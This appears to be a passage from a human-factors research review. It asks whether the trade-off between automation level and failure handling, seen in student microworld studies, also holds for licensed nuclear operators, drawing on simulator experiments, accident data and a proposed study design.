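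More recent automation research with professional operators has mostly addressed other questions. In their 2021 article on transparency, Skraaning and Jamieson studied how clearly displays show what automation is doing, not how much of the work it does. The newer Halden experiments on systemic failures will test the lumberjack model only if they also vary the degree of automation.

Practical obstacles explain part of the shortage. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) wanted to study automation for advanced reactors at Idaho National Laboratory. Most of those reactors were still in early design, so full-scale simulators and trained operators were hard to find. The team instead built a simulation of a fictional chemical plant that people without operating experience could run. The 101 participants in their first experiment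 were psychology students.

Their second experiment, on an improved version of the simulation, found the trade-off clearly. More automation kept the process closer to its targets in normal conditions, but awareness and performance were worse when there was a fault. In one of the four settings, called "adaptable", operators chose which tasks to hand over to the automation. This setting is relevant to the FITNESS experiment, where participants could ignore the procedure software and showed no measurable loss during failures. Le Blanc and colleagues hoped that the choice would give operators the benefits of automation without the losses. Routine performance was better than with a fixed, intermediate level of automation, but awareness and fault handling were not, and they concluded that adaptable automation had not avoided the trade-off.

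## Whether microworld findings carry over to experienced operators

The students in Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues' second experiment showed the trade-off while running a simulated chemical plant, but the licensed crews in HAMMLAB showed no detectable trade-off while testing a nuclear plant's relief valves. The experiments differed in the people, the simulator, the task and the fault, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. Jamieson and Skraaning emphasize the complexity of real work and the experience of the people who do it. Endsley thinks automation may do little harm in the HAMMLAB task, whoever performs it.

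### The argument against generalization

The case that Jamieson and Skraaning make against applying laboratory results to control rooms comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.
2. Experienced operators work differently from students with a few hours of training.
3. The evidence for the lumberjack model comes mostly from students using simple systems.
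4. Therefore, the effect need not appear in a control room.

The conclusion follows, but it claims only that the effect "need not appear". To claim that the effect is absent, or too small to matter, one must also assume that complexity and experience weaken it, and they could instead strengthen it. An operator who has lost track of a nuclear plant has far more to catch up on than a student who has lost track of a robotic arm. An operator who has used a reliable system for years has also had much more time to stop checking it than a student who uses one for an afternoon in a laboratory.

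Jamieson and Skraaning call complex systems "essentially unpredictable" because their behaviour emerges from interactions among many parts. They therefore prefer to build up knowledge from prototypes and experiments in complex settings rather than deduce predictions from a general model. But this premise is about equipment, so it does not rule out the lumberjack model's claims about people. Even if engineers cannot foresee how a leak, a bad sensor and a controller will combine, people may still check a system less after it has worked for a long time.

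The premise also limits what the HAMMLAB researchers can conclude from their own experiments. If results from one system don't predict what happens in another, a study of eight crews testing relief valves is of little use to someone designing automation for an airliner, or even for a different job in the same plant. To generalize from HAMMLAB to complex work settings, the researchers have to assume that automation affects people in similar ways across complex systems, which is the kind of general prediction they distrust.

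Licensed operators make fewer errors than students on the same simulators, which is good evidence for the premise about experience. But they could still be susceptible to a particular effect of automation, so the argument also needs a mechanism by which experience weakens that effect.

### How experience might protect operators

Knowledge of the plant could help operators recover quickly after losing track. If the procedure software displays every relief valve as closed while the reactor pressure keeps falling, a licensed operator will notice the conflict and suspect the display, whereas a student may not. Such knowledge helps only when the situation follows patterns the expert knows. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but have little or no advantage when the pieces are placed at random. If plant knowledge protects operators, the trade-off should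 be small when a fault leaves physical traces, but should return when the fault is in the software's logic, such as a skipped step that has not yet affected the plant.

Operators also practise for failures. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, list 20 scenarios from 165 training sessions of Korean crews on full-scope simulators. In one, which crews ran 11 times, a steam generator tube ruptures and the computerized procedure system also fails. This is close to the failure that Wickens and colleagues wanted to see in HAMMLAB, so at least some licensed crews have rehearsed something like it. If training is what protects crews, it should help much more with rehearsed failures than with unfamiliar ones.

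Regardless of skill, operators may also check the automation more carefully in a simulator than on a quiet night shift, because anyone who enters a simulator for training or research expects something to go wrong. If so, even full-scope simulator studies would understate the trade-off in a working plant.

Crew members can also catch one another's mistakes. Park and colleagues' 2024 report compares crews with operators who worked alone on the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), a simplified Korean simulator of a pressurized water reactor. The researchers counted how many errors were later corrected.

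| Activity in which the error occurred | Corrected by licensed crews, full-scope digital control room | Corrected by operators working alone, CNS |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 15 of 27 | 1 of 12 |
| Planning the response | 40 of 146 | 1 of 6 |
| Carrying out actions | 10 of 77 | 1 of 9 |

The comparison is rough because the tasks and simulators differed, and the crews' figures include errthat operators corrected themselves. Still, crews corrected more than half of the errors in gathering information, while operators working alone corrected almost none. Crews were hardly any better than lone operators at correcting errors in actions. A crew is therefore most likely to help operators notice that something on the screen is wrong.

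Working in a crew helps only to the extent that its members look at different things. If each of three operators independently has a 30% chance of missing a false reading, all three will miss it about 3% of the time. If they all take the reading from the same procedure display, the chance could be close to 30%. If crews do provide this protection, a licensed operator working alone should show the trade-off, and a crew of students should be partly protected. The FITNESS participants worked alone and showed no detectable loss, which counts slightly against this explanation, but the experiment was very small.

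If skilled operators adjust how they work to keep their performance steady, as Loft suggests, experience would hide the trade-off without removing it. Students have fewer ways to adjust, so they would show the trade-off even when the work is less demanding.

Finally, people who have used a system for years may learn when it tends to fail and watch it more closely at those times. This learning can help only if failures depend on conditions the operator can recognize, and in most laboratory studies the failures are random. It is also a poor explanation for the HAMMLAB result, because the procedure software was new to the crews, who could have relied only on their experience with other automation.

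### Explanations that do not depend on experience

Endsley's alternative explanations concern the work the crews did, and they apply to students as well as operators. One is that a checklist may protect people better than continuous control because it divides the work into steps with visible results. A controller that holds a tank's water level steady, by contrast, can compensate for a leak for an hour, hiding it until the controller reaches its limit.

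If she is right, students who run the same valve test with the same software should show no trade-off either, but licensed operators should show one when they have to take over from the level controller.

If she is right about competing tasks, the trade-off should appear once operators have enough other work, which researchers could test by varying the amount. She also suggests that clear displays prevent the trade-off, in which case it should return for both experts and students if the screen stops showing what the software is doing. She cites Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), among other studies, as evidence that such displays help, so Jamieson has reason to take this explanation seriously.

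Even with student participants, the full trade-off did not appear in a microworld experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues (2020). The students tracked the position and behaviour of vessels around a simulated submarine. Some had no automation, some had a low degree that helped them acquire and analyse information, and some had a high degree that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either stopped working or gave incorrect advice.

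Compared with no automation, a low degree of automation improved performance moderately but reduced situation awareness. A high degree improved performance further and lowered workload, without reducing awareness any further. Students with either degree could return to manual control when they knew the automation was off, and those with the high degree also coped with its incorrect advice.

So the step from analysis to decision, which the 2014 meta-analysis treated as critical, brought benefits without a detectable extra loss during failures. Expertise can't explain this result, because the participants were students. They also had other tasks to perform without automation, so competing work doesn't reliably produce the trade-off. Like the HAMMLAB result, this one doesn't establish that any loss is negligible. It mainly shows that contrasting the laboratory with the control room is too simple,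 because results also vary between laboratory studies.

### The accident record

Endsley's case that the effect extends to experienced operators rests largely on accidents. She classified 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected in 2019, and found loss of situation awareness or being out of the loop in 58% of them, confusion about what the automation was doing in 27%, and difficulty directing it in 36%. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

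Endsley also looked at contributing causes. In 61% of the cases, complex automation logic did not perform as expected or as the situation required. In 38%, someone selected the wrong mode or accidentally disengaged the system, and in 8% the automation acted on erroneous inputs. There were only 26 cases, so 58% is 15 cases and 8% is two. Endsley classified the cases herself, and another reader might sort some of them differently, since a confused pilot has usually lost some situation awareness as well.

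Even so, the list is strong evidence that experience doesn't make people immune to losing track of automation, since professional pilots have done so, sometimes with fatal results. Jamieson and Skraaning can accept this, because without records of how much crews flew at each degree of automation, a list of accidents cannot show that the problem gets worse as automation increases.

Suppose crews were using a lot of automation in 20 of the 26 accidents and only a little in the other six. Whether the accident rate was higher with a lot of automation would depend on how much airlines flew that way. If they flew half their hours with a lot of automation, the accident rate per hour would be more than three times as high as with a little. If they flew 90% of their hours that way, it would be only about 37% as high. The two rates would be equal if they flew 20/26, or 77%, of their hours that way.

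The model predicts what happens after automation fails, so testing it would require the number of failures at each degree of automation rather than flying hours. That count would have to include failures that crews handled so easily that nobody reported them. Researchers would also have to allow for other differences between aircraft, since those with more automation tend to be newer.

Endsley also cites a new set of car accidents involving automated steering and speed control to support the model's predictions. These have the same problem with exposure, and most drivers are not trained professionals, so the accidents add little to the question of expertise.

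### Novices and licensed operators on the same tasks

Direct comparisons avoid the problem of exposure because researchers control who does what. The NRC, the U.S. nuclear regulator, set up its Human Performance Test Facility to measure what supports safe control-room operation. Licensed operators are hard to recruit, so the researchers wanted to know whether students could take their place. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared three of its studies:

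| Participants | Simulator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 71 students | Digital, touchscreen | 12 steps of checking, detecting changes and operating controls |
| 18 operators | The same | The same |
| 30 operators | Older analog type | 69-step procedure for a loss of all alternating-current power |

The researchers followed a principle called "equal but different", simplifying the plant and the procedure until students could do the work while aiming to match the kind and amount of mental effort an operator experiences. Students and operators who used the touchscreen simulator did not differ significantly on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and about 60% of each group rated their overall workload as low. The groups also did not differ significantly on measures of heart rate, brain activity and blood flow in the brain. On another questionnaire, operators reported less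 demand than students on a few scales.

Lin and colleagues conclude that students can serve as models of expert operators. Their results support this only for simplified tasks, because the 18 operators did the students' version of the work. Of the 30 operators who followed the more realistic procedure, 12 rated their overall workload as high, compared with one of the 18. In these studies, changing the simulator and the task affected workload ratings more than changing the people. The comparison between 71 students and 18 operators had 80% power only for differences of about 0.75 standard deviations, so smaller differences could easily have gone undetected.

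Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), at Idaho National Laboratory and Chosun University in South Korea, compared errors instead. In *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, they tested 20 professional operators and 20 nuclear engineering students on the Rancor Microworld, a simplified nuclear plant that one person runs on a laptop. Students trained for about three hours and operators for about two. Everyone then completed three scenarios of normal operations, such as starting up the plant, and three involving faults. An error was any departure from the expected actions, even if the participant corrected it later.

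Park and colleagues' 2024 report lists the same Rancor counts alongside results from the CNS and from licensed crews on full-scope simulators. An omission here means leaving out a task rather than doing it wrongly.

| Simulator | Participants | Errors / opportunities | Errors per 1,000 opportunities | Share that were omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor | Students | 78 / 8,307 | 9.4 | 5% |
| Rancor | Operators | 54 / 8,368 | 6.5 | 30% |
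| CNS | Students | 86 / 9,048 | 9.5 | 31% |
| CNS | Operators | 28 / 9,360 | 3.0 | 46% |
| Full-scope | Licensed crews | 189 / 31,962 | 5.9 | 69% |

Operators made fewer errors than students on both simplified simulators, Rancor and the more complex CNS, and their advantage was greater on the CNS. Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) compared 36 operators with 36 students in *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity* and found a significant interaction between expertise and complexity (p = .021). They report that students' error rate rose from 0.9% on Rancor to 1.7% on the CNS, while operators' rate stayed at about 0.5% to 0.6%.

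The counts in the table give somewhat different results, since the students' rate is almost the same on both simulators and the operators' rate is lower on the CNS. Yang and colleagues may have averaged the rates of individual runs, which would give errors in short scenarios more weight. Either way, the gap between students and operators widens with complexity, as Jamieson and Skraaning would expect.

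Professional operators' errors were mostly wrong actions on Rancor but mostly omissions on full-scope simulators, so a microworld can change the kind of mistake that even experts make. Rancor also cannot reproduce ten of the 22 types of task that researchers record on full-scope simulators. The missing ones include diagnosing a fault, judging the overall state of the plant, predicting what it will do and giving instructions to colleagues, all of which are central to situation awareness. The CNS includes the first three of these tasks.

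None of these comparisons tests the trade-off itself, which is a difference in performance between two degrees of automation. Two groups can perform equally well on average but be affected differently by automation. Suppose students take 30 seconds to handle a failure with little automation and 50 seconds with a lot, while operators take 40 seconds either way. Both groups average 40 seconds, but only the students are slower with more automation. If operators took 10 and 30 seconds instead, they would be much faster than the students on average but would show the same 20-second loss. Lin and colleagues leave automation to future research.

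### The one comparison that involved automation

Park and colleagues came closest to the question in their 2024 report, which analysed start-ups on Rancor with automatic and manual control of the rods that regulate the reactor. With automatic control, participants set a target and pressed "Go". With manual control, they chose one of four rods and moved it while watching its position. During the start-up, they also had to keep the core temperature below 399°C with bypass valves, or the reactor would shut down. Fifteen students and 15 operators completed each kind of start-up.

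Park and colleagues found that students were about 4.1 times as likely to make an error on automated tasks as on manual ones (p < .1). Operators were 1.7 times as likely, but this difference was not significant. Many students stopped watching the core temperature while the automation moved the rods. The researchers suggest that enough expertise may prevent this problem.

The results seem to show a small complacency effect in students but not in professionals, though the evidence is weak. The report calls 4.1 and 1.7 regression coefficients but interprets them as multiples, so they are presumably odds ratios. A raw coefficient of 4.1 in this kind of analysis would mean odds about 60 times as high, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of only 0.094 between automation and errors.

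The report also doesn't test whether the two groups differ. If the p-value for students was between .05 and .1, and the estimate for operators was about equally precise, the difference between the groups would have a p-value of roughly .4. The operators may have had the same problem, to the same or a lesser degree.

The error rate per task is also misleading, because the automatic start-up had fewer tasks. If a manual start-up has ten tasks and an automatic one has four, a participant who makes one error in each has an error rate of 10% by hand and 25% with automation. The automation worked throughout these start-ups, so the analysis doesn't show how either group copes when automation fails.

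### Crossing expertise with realism

Students in a microworld differ from operators in a full-scope simulator in both expertise and environment. *The importance of assessing both expert and non-expert populations* argues that researchers need non-experts to separate the effects of practice and expertise from those of the operational environment. For the lumberjack model, this means testing students and operators in both environments, with a low and a high degree of automation in each.

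All participants could carry out a relief-valve test like the one in HAMMLAB. With low automation, the software would display the steps and the plant data. With high automation, it would also operate the valves. After a long period without problems, the software would report that an open valve was closed, and each participant would encounter only this one failure. The main result would be how much longer people with high automation took to isolate the valve than people with low automation. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of losses:

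| Explanation | Students, microworld | Operators, microworld | Students, realistic simulator | Operators, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is general | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Experience protects | Loss | Little or none | Loss | Little or none |
| Complexity removes the effect | Loss | Loss | Little or none | Little or none |
| Only experience in a realistic setting protects | Loss | Loss | Loss | Little or none |
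| The checklist protects | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |

If no group showed a loss, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a continuous task such as controlling a water level. If Endsley's explanation is right, the loss should then appear in all four groups.

Students could not run a full-scope simulator after three hours of training. The researchers could use the CNS as the more realistic setting, although it is still much simpler than a real control room, or they could have students perform only the valve test on a full-scope simulator while trained staff run the rest of the plant. But the microworld may be so easy for licensed operators that nothing slows them down. Adjusting the difficulty for each group, as the NRC's researchers did, would help, but the groups would then be doing different tasks.

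The greatest obstacle is the number of operators needed. If high automation delayed students by 0.8 standard deviations and didn't delay operators at all, researchers would need 49 people in each combination of expertise and automation, or 98 operators in total, to detect the difference with 80% power. To detect an equally large difference between the two environments in how much experience protects people, they would need 98 people in each of eight groups, 392 of them operators. Testing whole crews would triple these numbers. Testing the same people repeatedly would reduce them, but the participants would no longer be surprised.

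Smaller experiments could test individual mechanisms. One could compare licensed operators working alone with operators in crews to see how much colleagues help. Another could have licensed operators run Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues' fictional chemical plant, where they would keep their habits of checking and prioritizing but have no knowledge of the plant. If they handled failures as well with high automation as with low, while students did not, knowledge of a particular plant could not explain the difference.
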